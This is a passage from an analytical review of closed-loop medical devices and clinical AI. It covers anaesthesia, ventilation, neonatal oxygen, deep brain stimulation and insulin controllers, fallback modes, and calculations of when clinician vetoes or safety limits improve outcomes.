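| 0 | 50 | 0 | 120 | 0 + 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 130 | 2 + 6.5 + 1 = 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 65 | 15 | 145 | 3 + 7.25 + 0.5 = 10.75 | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 15 | 160 | 3 + 8 + 0 = 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 10 | 170 | 2 + 8.5 − 0.5 = 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 170 | 0 + 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 | 7.5 |

The ceiling limits the dose in minutes 2 and 3, so the patient gets slightly less drug than the formula calls for. She still returns to the target, though perhaps a little later than she would have without the ceiling.

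In the last row, the patient is back at 50, where she started, but the pump is running at 7.5 instead of 6. While the ceiling held the rate down, the controller kept adding up errors it could not correct, a problem engineers call integral windup. The usual fix is to stop adding errors while the ceiling is binding. With the same readings, that would have brought the rate back to 6 by minute 5. Designers therefore have to build the controller with limits in mind. If a hospital adds its own ceiling to a controller that lacks this correction, the patient may get too much drug just after the ceiling stops binding.

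### Anaesthesia

Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three medical centres to closed-loop propofol or to propofol that an anaesthetist adjusted with the help of the same index. They compared the groups on a global score:

global score = (median error + wobble) / percentage of time in the target range

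The median error is the typical gap from the target, as a percentage of the target, and wobble is how much that gap fluctuates. A lower score is better, and closed-loop control scored lower. The score measures only how well the machine or the anaesthetist kept the BIS to its target, and does not include complications or whether patients woke up confused.

Smaller trials do not always find closed-loop control more accurate. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a multicentre randomized trial that supports closed-loop control at that age, summarises two earlier trials in children. In one, with 42 patients aged 7 to 14, the closed-loop group spent more time with a bispectral index between 40 and 60. In the other, with 40 children having heart surgery, the two groups stayed near the target about equally well, but the closed-loop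 group received less propofol and less phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

That second result matters because propofol lowers blood pressure. A controller that tracks only the BIS could hold it at 50 while the patient's blood pressure falls. In the heart-surgery trial in children, blood circulation was about equally stable in both groups. *Robotic Anesthesia* reports another small trial in open-heart surgery, with 22 patients in each group. The closed-loop group had less hypotension, apparently because the controller gave less propofol at the start. These trials automated the anaesthetic and recorded blood pressure as a side effect. The FDA lists machines that control blood pressure itself, by adjusting fluids or drugs, as a separate kind of closed-loop device. Evidence about propofol controllers cannot show how well those machines work.

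*Robotic Anesthesia* judged closed-loop anaesthesia at least as good as manual control, which seems fair for keeping measurements near their targets. The protocol *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion of propofol* describes a trial design that is more useful for assessing patient outcomes. A controller adjusts both propofol and the painkiller remifentanil, and neuropsychologists test patients' thinking after surgery without knowing which patients had the controller.

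In that protocol, the controller's target is a BIS of 50, within a range of 40 to 60. People chose those figures, and the controller cannot change them. But a target range does not limit the dose. If the BIS stays at 65 however much propofol the patient gets, a controller with no dose ceiling will keep raising the rate.

### Ventilators and oxygen

Researchers have tested whether better tracking improves outcomes in intensive care and neonatal units. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which compared INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automatic ventilator mode, with conventional ventilation in critically ill adults. In *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (2026), Franz, Maiwald and colleagues tested automatic oxygen control in infants born at 23 to 27 weeks of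 pregnancy.

| | Adults on ventilators | Extremely preterm infants |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 1,201 | 1,072 |
| Intensive care units | 7 | 32 |
| Main outcome | Median days alive and off the ventilator, out of 28 | Death or a major complication |
| With automatic control | 16.7 days | 39% |
| With manual control | 16.3 days | 41% |
| Deaths, automatic | 37.2% | 9% |
| Deaths, manual | 36.5% | 9% |

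Chance could easily explain the differences in both trials.

INTELLiVENT-ASV adjusts the size and rate of breaths according to the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out. It adjusts the oxygen, and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, according to a pulse oximeter. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal of the trial on a critical-care website, gives the starting target for oxygen saturation as 92–96% for most patients and 95–99% after a brain injury, when the clinician also controlled the pressure by hand. Clinicians could override these presets at any time. During weaning, the machine automatically raises the carbon dioxide target, but only by a preprogrammed amount, and it restores the earlier level of support if the patient deteriorates.

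The automatic mode did ventilate patients better by the trial's own measure. In the conventional group, 45% of patients were in a zone the researchers had defined as critical, compared with 27% in the automatic group, but only 13% of patients had enough data for this analysis. Severe lack of oxygen was also less common with automatic ventilation (16% versus 21%), as were rescue treatments such as turning the patient face down (14% versus 20%). These differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

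Several things could explain why the better ventilation did not get patients off the ventilator sooner. The comparison group received careful treatment under a written protocol, in units with an interest in ventilation research. About half of the patients needed a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and better ventilator settings may do little for an injured brain. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might help more in hospitals with fewer specialists, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The result is compatible with anything from a 14% lower to a 25% higher rate of death over 28 days, so the trial does not establish that automatic ventilation is safe, although The Bottom Line concludes that it does.

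Automatic ventilation can reduce clinicians' work. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a study of 24 patients with severe lung injury, clinicians made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automatic mode and 17 without it. Patients also spent more time at the best oxygen level (78% versus 44%). But the automatic mode gave slightly larger breaths (7.9 versus 7.2 millilitres per kilogram), and large breaths can injure damaged lungs. When a controller improves one measure but slightly worsens another, someone has to decide which matters more.

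The difference between holding a target and improving outcomes is even clearer for preterm infants. Too little oxygen can kill them or damage the brain, and too much can damage the eyes, so holding the right level should help. Automatic controllers hold it better than manual control does. *Reducing Brain Injury of Preterm Infants in the Delivery Room* describes a trial in which 34 infants spent 24 hours under each type of control. Their oxygen levels were within the range set by the clinician 71% of the time with automatic control and 61% with manual control.

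Franz and colleagues then tested whether this prevents death, serious bowel disease, chronic lung disease or severe eye disease. It made little difference to any of them. The trial stopped early because it recruited too few infants, and its result is compatible with anything from 35% lower to 24% higher odds of a bad outcome, so a modest benefit remains possible. Nurses could also adjust the oxygen by hand in both groups, which would narrow the difference between them. Or the range itself may be a poor guide to what harms these infants, in which case no controller could help much by keeping them within it.

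Longer-term results may differ. *Statistical analysis plan for the FiO2-C trial* specifies a second main outcome, death or impaired development at two years of age. So far, the evidence on development comes from a weaker design. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* mentions one unit that found no significant difference at two years between children from before and after it introduced automatic oxygen control.

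Franz and colleagues recorded four serious incidents involving the software, with no apparent harm to any infant. They conclude that hospitals might consider long-term automatic control a safe way to reduce caregivers' workload, but that each algorithm should be tested before routine use. Neither conclusion requires the software to make better decisions than a nurse.

### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

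Some people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes in the brain that deliver a constant current. Adaptive stimulation varies the current. According to Marks and colleagues, the device usually tracks beta waves, brain activity at about 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when movement is slow. A single-threshold controller switches between a higher and a lower current when beta activity crosses one threshold. A dual-threshold controller uses an upper and a lower threshold and changes the current less often.

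The clinician finds the limits by trying different currents after the operation. The lower limit is the current at which symptoms start to improve, and the upper limit is the current at which side effects appear. The controller should work between them.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) enrolled 68 people who were already stable on constant stimulation. Participants used a diary to record the outcome, which was the hours each day when their symptoms were well controlled ("on" time) without troublesome involuntary movements. This outcome is closer to what patients care about than the BIS or an oxygen reading. Marks and colleagues report a gain of 1.3 hours a day with the dual-threshold controller.

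The researchers call the gain statistically significant, but the trial was not designed to establish it. They randomized participants only between the two adaptive modes. Everyone had constant stimulation first and knew when the adaptive treatment began, so hope or the passage of time could account for some of the improvement. The published abstract describes the gain as exploratory. The trial mainly tested whether most participants avoided losing much on-time. The researchers decided after the fact to count a loss of less than two hours a day as acceptable. By that threshold, 91% of participants passed with the dual-threshold controller and 79% with the single-threshold one.

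Better comparisons exist or are under way. HMP Global Learning Network's *Adaptive deep brain stimulation shows promise enhancing Parkinson disease treatment* describes a blinded trial by Oehrn and colleagues in which each participant received both adaptive and constant stimulation. Movement and quality of life were better with adaptive stimulation, but this was a feasibility trial, meant to show whether a larger one is worthwhile. Marks and colleagues also mention a double-blind trial by the company Newronika, whose results were not yet available.

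### The iLet bionic pancreas

With the devices described so far, clinicians choose targets or limits for each patient. The iLet, an insulin pump for type 1 diabetes made by Beta Bionics, removes most of those choices. Other automated pumps need some insulin settings to start, such as the patient's background rate and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, and patients have to count the carbohydrate in each meal. The iLet needs only the patient's body weight. It starts dosing immediately, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin, and adapts to the patient over time.

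At mealtimes, patients tell the iLet which meal they are having and whether it is usual for them, larger or smaller. The iLet estimates the insulin they need and delivers about three-quarters of it at once. Patients cannot change the dose or give themselves extra insulin through the pump. They can still choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 milligrams per decilitre, and can set a different one for part of the day.

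*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports a 13-week comparison at 16 American centres. The researchers assigned 219 adults and children to the iLet bionic pancreas and 107 to continue their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin, a blood marker of average glucose over the previous two to three months.

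| | iLet | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Glycated haemoglobin after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Time with very low glucose (median) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe low-glucose events per 100 participants a year | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Unscheduled visits | 64 | 12 |

People with the iLet also spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, after adjustment for differences at the start. These improvements are worthwhile. Russell and colleagues note that only about 20% of Americans with type 1 diabetes reach the recommended glycated haemoglobin level of below 7%, so the settings that patients and clinicians choose together often do not work well. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, says that when 90 people from the comparison group switched to the iLet for another 13 weeks,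 their glucose also improved, without more low-glucose episodes. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a meta-analysis, also finds lower glycated haemoglobin and more time in range.

One objection clinicians could still raise is safety. Episodes of severe low glucose, in which the patient is too impaired to treat it without help, were more frequent with the iLet. The rates imply roughly ten events in the iLet group and three in the other, though the groups differed in size. Chance could explain this difference (*p* = 0.39), but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. Time spent with very low glucose, a more sensitive measure, was almost the same in both groups, which is fairly reassuring.

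Patients may also need more help from the clinic, at least at first. Adjusted for group size, people with the iLet made about two and a half times as many unscheduled visits as the comparison group. According to NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management*, the most common adverse event was high glucose caused by problems with the pump equipment. If the tube under the skin comes loose, insulin does not reach the patient, whatever dose the iLet sets. The researchers had given the iLet group, but not the comparison group, ketone meters and instructions for such failures.

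A clinician may also want a lower target than 110 for a particular patient, or a temporary reduction in insulin that the device does not offer. The average result of 7.3% is still above the recommended level. People who started with higher glucose gained more, so a patient who already manages well would give up control of the doses for a smaller benefit. A patient who disagrees with a dose can still influence it by reporting a larger meal than she is eating. The device would then adapt to false information, and the clinician might have trouble finding out why.

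The trial does not establish that taking settings away from clinicians and patients improved the results. Only 30% of the comparison group had an automated pump, and the rest used ordinary pumps or injections, so part of the benefit comes from automation in general. Excluding everyone who had used an automated pump before the trial increased the advantage in glycated haemoglobin from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that the advantage is smaller for people who already have one. A direct test would give two groups the same algorithm and let clinicians adjust the doses in only one group.

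The iLet does not override a clinician's dose limit, because the clinician cannot set one. Any maximum dose has to come from the manufacturer. Clinicians agree to this by prescribing the device, and patients by wearing it. In the trial, 9% of patients stopped early.

### Faulty readings and unusual patients

A controller usually handles a missing reading better than a wrong one. Suppose a preterm infant's oxygen saturation is 94%, but the oximeter has slipped and reads 80%. The controller raises the oxygen, and when the reading stays low, raises it again. A controller that tracks its target closely will do this faster than one that responds slowly, and the nurse's upper limit on oxygen may be the infant's only protection until somebody notices the error.

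Sensors can give wrong readings in everyday use. The signals that control adaptive brain stimulation are about a millionth of a volt, and Marks and colleagues explain that the heart's electrical activity can overlap with the brain's beta waves. Spinal stimulators for chronic pain measure the nerve fibres' response to each pulse and adjust the next pulse to keep that response constant, but they may pick up interference from shop theft detectors and induction cookers. Even with a clean signal, the number of active fibres may change while the measured response stays the same, because the spinal cord has moved away from both the sensor and the stimulating electrode.

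A controller can also fail with a perfect sensor if the patient no longer responds as the designers expected. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider changes such as worsening disease, a meal, a new position in bed, or another treatment that affects the same variable. That other treatment may also be automatic. For example, one controller might raise the propofol, which lowers the blood pressure, and a second might then give a drug to raise it. Each controller could keep its own variable on target while the patient receives more and more of both drugs. Separate ceilings on the two drugs would stop this.

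Feedback is especially dangerous when raising the dose past some point reverses its effect. Marks and colleagues give the example of stimulating the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, where slightly too much current can make symptoms worse instead of better. A controller designed on the assumption that more current helps would respond by raising the current further, so the error would grow at each step even though the controller was working as designed. A ceiling just below the point of reversal prevents this, unless the controller can exceed the ceiling whenever its error is large.

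Trial results apply least to such patients, because researchers often exclude them. ACTiVE excluded people with unreliable pulse oximetry, severe obesity, or nerve and muscle diseases that can prolong ventilation. These exclusions were reasonable for a first large trial, but the results cannot show how the ventilator performs when the oximeter is misleading.

### Fallback modes and alarms

The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. In guidance that is not legally binding, the agency asks manufacturers to list the hazards they foresee and explain how they have dealt with each one, including by designing safe fallback modes and telling the user what has happened. It also defines entrance criteria as the information a device needs before automatic control begins, and exit criteria as the information the device gives the user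 when automatic control is ending.

What counts as a safe fallback depends on the treatment:

- If the glucose sensor stops sending data, the iLet continues to deliver background insulin according to the pattern it has already worked out, gives meal doses as usual, and makes corrections if the patient enters a blood test result.
- An adaptive brain stimulator may return to constant stimulation.
- The NeuroPace epilepsy stimulator suspends all therapy after certain faults. A clinician has to reprogram it, or replace it if the battery is exhausted.

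Stopping altogether would be a bad choice for a ventilator. Even for the iLet, continuing without sensor data is a compromise, because an insulin pattern that suited the patient yesterday may deliver too much today. In the trial, the iLet had no sensor data for dosing decisions about 10% of the time it was in use.

Marks and colleagues recommend that the device repeatedly check whether its readings make sense, for example by detecting a negative value for a quantity that cannot be negative. When a check fails, the device should alert someone and usually switch to its fallback, and it should return to automatic control only after the problem has cleared. The device must also show clearly that it is in manual mode. Otherwise, the clinician may believe the machine is still adjusting the treatment, leaving nobody in control of it.

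The person who responds to the alarm may also be poorly prepared to take over. The FDA warns that people who interact less with a patient and a device may understand the state of both less well when they need to intervene. A message that the sensor has failed is therefore more useful if it also shows the last reliable reading, the current dose and how long the fault has lasted.

All of this works only if the device detects the fault. A preterm infant can have an oxygen saturation of 80%, so a simple check will accept that reading from the slipped oximeter. Only the clinician's limit then restricts the dose.

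### Time spent at the limit

The trials give good reason to let controllers make frequent adjustments within limits. In several, the controller kept closer to the target than clinicians or patients did, and it often saved work. In the two largest trials, patients did about as well with the controller as without it, but not clearly better.

Averages over a whole operation, a stay in intensive care or 13 weeks cannot show whether a controller should be allowed to exceed a clinician's limit. Suppose a controller spends 2% of its time at a clinician's ceiling, and the patient is outside the target range for all of that time. If removing the ceiling brought the patient into range for all of that time, total time in range would rise by only two percentage points. If removing it caused a fatal overdose in one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 patients would probably record none. In either case,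 the trial's main result would barely change.

Device logs would be more informative. Researchers could identify every period in which a controller stayed at its ceiling and find out why afterwards from blood tests or the patient's notes. If most of these patients had needed more treatment, clinicians would have a reason to set higher ceilings for similar patients. Letting the controller exceed the ceiling by itself would be justified only if it could also distinguish these patients, at the time, from those with a faulty sensor.

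## Who is right when clinician and machine disagree

When a controller computes a setting outside the clinician's limit, its estimate conflicts with the clinician's judgement. Knowing which of them is right more often overall is not enough to settle the conflict, as a short calculation shows.

### Disagreements over yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a machine makes the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time and a clinician 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the machine errs no more often in the cases the clinician gets wrong than in the others. In 100 cases:

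- both are right in 72;
- only the machine is right in 18;
- only the clinician is right in 8;
- both are wrong in 2.

They disagree in 26 cases, and the machine is right in 18 of those, or 69%. A rule that always follows the machine therefore gains something in 18 cases and loses something in 8. It pays only if a wrongful override costs less than 18/8 = 2.25 times what a rightful one gains. For a machine with accuracy *m* and a clinician with accuracy *c*, the break-even ratio is

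[*m*/(1 − *m*)] / [*c*/(1 − *c*)].

If a correct override spares the patient an unnecessary blood test and a wrong one leaves a clot in the lung untreated, the wrong override does far more than 2.25 times the harm that the correct one prevents. The clinician's decision should then stand, even though she is less accurate than the system.

The clinician's and the machine's errors are often not independent, because the same misleading test result can lead both to the wrong answer. If both are wrong in 8 cases instead of 2, with the same overall accuracies, they disagree in only 14 cases, and the machine is right in 12 (86%). The break-even ratio rises to 6. Shared errors strengthen the case for following the machine in a disagreement. But 8 of the machine's 10 errors now occur without disagreement, so the clinician's judgement in the individual case cannot protect against them.

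Facts that only the clinician knows have the opposite effect. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 cases she knows something the machine has no data on, such as a knee that gave way last week. In those 20 cases she is right 90% of the time and the machine 60%. In the other 80 she is right 77.5% of the time and the machine 97.5%. Overall, the machine is still right 90% of the time and the clinician 80%, but if their errors are independent within each group, the clinician is right in 86% of the disagreements in those 20 cases, and the machine in 92% of the disagreements in the other 80.

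The direction of the disagreement matters even more for safety limits. A machine that can go below a therapist's minimum level of support overrides her only when it estimates that the patient needs less. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients can safely walk with less than the minimum and the other 900 cannot, and that the machine judges this correctly for 90% of patients in each group and the therapist for 80%.

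| Disagreement | Patient is safe below the floor | Patient is not safe below the floor | Machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine would go below the floor, therapist would not | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Therapist would go below the floor, machine would not | 8 | 162 | 95% |

The machine is still right in 69% of all 260 disagreements, but in only 20% of those where it would go below the floor. Most of the clinic's patients need the floor, so a 10% error rate among them produces more false clearances than true ones in these disagreements. If 900 of the 1,000 patients could safely do with less support, the machine would usually be right when it disagreed in this way. Anyone who proposes to let a machine pass a limit therefore needs to know how often patients at that limit need to go past it.

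### The value of a veto

A clinician can also review each decision of the 90% machine and reverse those she thinks wrong. If she catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly reverses a share *r* of its correct decisions, the accuracy of the pair is

*m* − *m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × *d*.

If a machine is right 90% of the time and the clinician reviewing its decisions catches 60% of its errors, she raises accuracy by 6 percentage points. Wrongly reversing 5% of its correct decisions lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, leaving it at 91.5%. Wrongly reversing 10% lowers it by 9 points, leaving it at 87%, which is worse than the machine alone. Her review stops improving accuracy when she reverses about one correct decision in 15.

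The veto helps only if she uses it selectively. If she reversed the machine whenever her own judgement differed, the pair would be right 80% of the time, the same as she is alone. Vetoes also become harder to justify as machines improve. If a machine is right 98% of the time and a clinician catches 60% of its errors, her vetoes lower overall accuracy once she reverses more than about 1.2% of its correct decisions.

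Every error counts the same in these figures. The clinician who leaves the pair at 87% prevents 6 errors and causes 9, but her veto is still worth having if the errors she prevents are, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as the ones she causes. It therefore makes sense to reserve vetoes for dangerous actions. A safety limit does roughly this, since it blocks the machine only when a setting goes out of bounds.

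### Experiments with clinicians, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. But according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, they did better than people without AI in 85% of studies.

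The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the person was better, the combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. We would expect this from the veto calculation, since a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn.

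*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same studies and disputes the pessimistic reading, arguing that the experimenters paid too little attention to whether people could learn. A clinician who works with one system for a year and hears how her patients fared might well learn when to distrust it, which a volunteer cannot do in a single session.

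Results in medicine are similar. Gupta's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case over to the other. A veto over a finished decision resembles the second arrangement. For language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians working with the AI did not always beat the AI alone, but it describes the evidence as preliminary.

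*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of them using the language model GPT-4, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and added comments.

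| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (average accuracy) | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the clinician did | 90% |

In Goh's trial, access to GPT-4 hardly helped. In the later trial the AI helped a good deal, possibly because it showed clinicians the disagreements, although the two trials also used different AI systems and measures. The gap between the teams and the AI alone in the later trial could be due to chance. If it was real, and the clinicians caught 60% of the AI's errors, they must have reversed about 12% of its correct answers for the teams to score 85%. The averages can't confirm this, so researchers would have to report separately how many errors clinicians caught and how many correct answers they changed to wrong ones.

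There are exceptions. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care more highly when physicians had revised an AI draft than when physicians or AI had written them alone. This result fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI combinations do better at creating content than at making decisions, but has little bearing on who should set a dose.

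The *JAMA* viewpoint by Emanuel and colleagues, as quoted in Medical Economics, concludes from this literature that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, having humans correct its errors is likely to make its performance worse. The viewpoint makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all the underlying data come from written cases and simulated tasks. The models are also out of date, so the viewpoint may understate what AI can now do. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution, citing medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement.

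The viewpoint is persuasive against routine review of every diagnosis by a less accurate person, but much less persuasive against safety limits. A clinician who reviews everything has many chances to change correct decisions to wrong ones, while a limit she set in advance affects only the few decisions that cross it.

### MIRA and the o1 models

*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) compared MIRA with physicians. MIRA scored 87.8% and the physicians 78.1%. MIRA uses OpenAI's GPT-4o inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a second AI program playing the patient, requests findings and tests, and then chooses a diagnosis and treatment. The cases came from the records of real emergency patients at one academic hospital and covered eight diagnoses.

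The first comparison group had six physicians, four of them residents. After the journal's referees objected, the researchers added four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience, and the 78.1% figure is for those four. According to Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, MIRA identified every case of appendicitis and 95.2% of pancreatitis cases, while these four physicians identified 88% and 78.6%, respectively.

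If their errors were independent, those overall scores would mean that MIRA alone was right in about 19 cases out of 100 and the physician alone in about 10, giving a break-even ratio of about 2. That ratio is unreliable because both worked from the same records and probably found some of the same cases hard.

MIRA also worked from more blood tests, ordering 51% of those in the original records while the board-certified physicians ordered 28%, though it ordered fewer scans. One referee remarked that an agent that is more accurate only because it orders more tests is expensive, but not necessarily intelligent. If the extra tests explain part of MIRA's lead in accuracy, some of the disagreements would disappear once the physician saw the results, and no override would be necessary.

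The hospital's records are publicly available, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them, as the researchers acknowledged at a referee's request. Newer models have done about as well or better in a later version of the system, MIRA-v2. It scored between 86.1% and 91.7% in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), depending on the language model.

The same paper shows how an average can hide weak spots. The paper's own system, Decision2Care, scored 86.5% overall, almost the same as the 86.1% of MIRA-v2 with the model GPT-OSS-120B. But Decision2Care was right in only 65% of heart failure cases, against 82% for MIRA-v2, and in 82% of urinary tract infections, against 60%. These percentages are imprecise because there were just 13 heart failure patients and 18 with urinary tract infections. Still, a hospital that compared only overall accuracy would not know which system to trust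 with heart failure patients.

Another comparison in 2026 tested OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* reports that the models outperformed physicians on six reasoning tasks, including assessing new emergency patients and planning treatment. Thomas Buckley, one of the study's first authors, said the results were a reason to fund clinical trials, but that AI was still very far from reproducing everything that goes into a physician's reasoning.

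TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), written by MIRA's developers, reaches a similarly modest conclusion. It presents MIRA as a co-pilot for routine tasks, with physicians keeping ultimate responsibility.

### The Kenyan trial

A trial in ordinary clinics shows how much patients benefit from better diagnoses. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who often see patients without a doctor. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit and offered advice, which they could ignore.

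Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the officer had AI Consult (odds 1.74 times as high), and the treatment plan too (1.71 times). But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of these officers' patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, though the result is compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers put this at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

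Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in each group, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also note that patients' outcomes depend on much besides the visit, and that these clinics already audited their care closely. A larger trial in poorer clinics might find a benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same network, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the software, but these figures again measure decisions, not recovery.

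### Clinicians who reject correct advice

The veto calculation depends on how often clinicians reverse correct decisions, and the Kenyan trial provides some direct evidence. The software showed a red alert when the model judged that an officer's notes contained something wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so it must have faulted many of the partial responses too.

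On this evidence, the officers rejected a lot of good advice. But they were not necessarily wrong in 91.8% of the disagreements, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being better than the officer's own plan. The panel also may not have known that a patient had refused a test or could not pay for it.

*RareLens* (2026) cites two psychological explanations for such refusals. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take a machine's advice when it conflicts with one's own view. Anchoring is a tendency to stick to a first hypothesis after new information arrives. epocrates reports that algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. That figure is a share of studies, so it doesn't measure how often an individual clinician turns down correct advice.

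Some apparent rejection of the machine's advice may be poor communication. In Goh's trial, the physicians had to put their own questions to GPT-4, and they may have received worse answers than the researchers got when testing it alone. Design and training can also change the rate. According to the earlier Kenyan study, its good results required active efforts to get clinicians to use the software. But such encouragement may also lead clinicians to accept wrong advice, which would lower the share of errors they catch in the veto calculation.

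One of the two reasons for letting a machine pass a limit without asking is that clinicians may often wrongly refuse its requests. The Kenyan alerts make this more plausible, but they concerned diagnoses and treatment plans in primary care. Nobody has shown that clinicians wrongly refuse as often when a controller at its limit shows them why the patient needs more. The trial also did not show whether patients fared worse when their officers ignored good advice.

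### What the test cases leave out

A fair test needs cases with a known answer, which excludes many of the cases in which a safety limit matters. The MIRA team reviewed 600 cases by hand and dropped 26 with incomplete data, for example when the chest X-ray behind a pneumonia diagnosis was missing. That is sensible for scoring, but a referee pointed out that missing data and ambiguity are normal in emergency medicine. When MIRA or a physician requested a test that the original patient never had, the simulation returned no result. The simulated patients also gave their histories from summaries that doctors had written afterwards, which probably made them clearer than a frightened person in pain. However, the researchers also simulated anxiety, paranoia and denial of the diagnosis, and Topol reports that these did not affect MIRA's performance.

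The "AI alone" in these tests also relied on clinicians to perform physical examinations. MIRA could ask for examination results only because a clinician had examined the real patient. In the Kenyan clinics, the officer still had to examine the patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer, Njeri, credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri heard the sign, a whooshing sound, through her stethoscope.

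Some cases may have no single right answer. Even after the researchers gave credit for instructions such as "continue home medications", the board-certified physicians' prescriptions differed from the original hospital's in 11.5% of decisions. A referee suggested that several treatments may have been acceptable. MIRA followed clinical guidelines more closely than the physicians did. Topol doubts that this is always good, because guidelines suit most patients but don't account for an individual's fears, needs or past experience. A physician who departs from a guideline for such a reason loses points in a test that rewards adherence.

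The most important omission is rare, severe harm. A physician checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for problems such as allergies, drug interactions and doses unsuitable for patients with kidney damage, and found 99.8% correct. That sample is too small to reveal a rare lethal error. Such an error would also barely lower an accuracy score, because the score counts lethal and harmless errors the same.

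The Kenyan trial was far larger, and independent reviewers linked none of its 33 serious adverse events to the software. But by a statistical rule of thumb, if an event does not occur in *n* patients, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. With 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group, the software could seriously harm about one patient in 1,600 without the trial detecting it. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary, but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients. Other research adds little evidence on safety. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed patient safety but rarely tested it.

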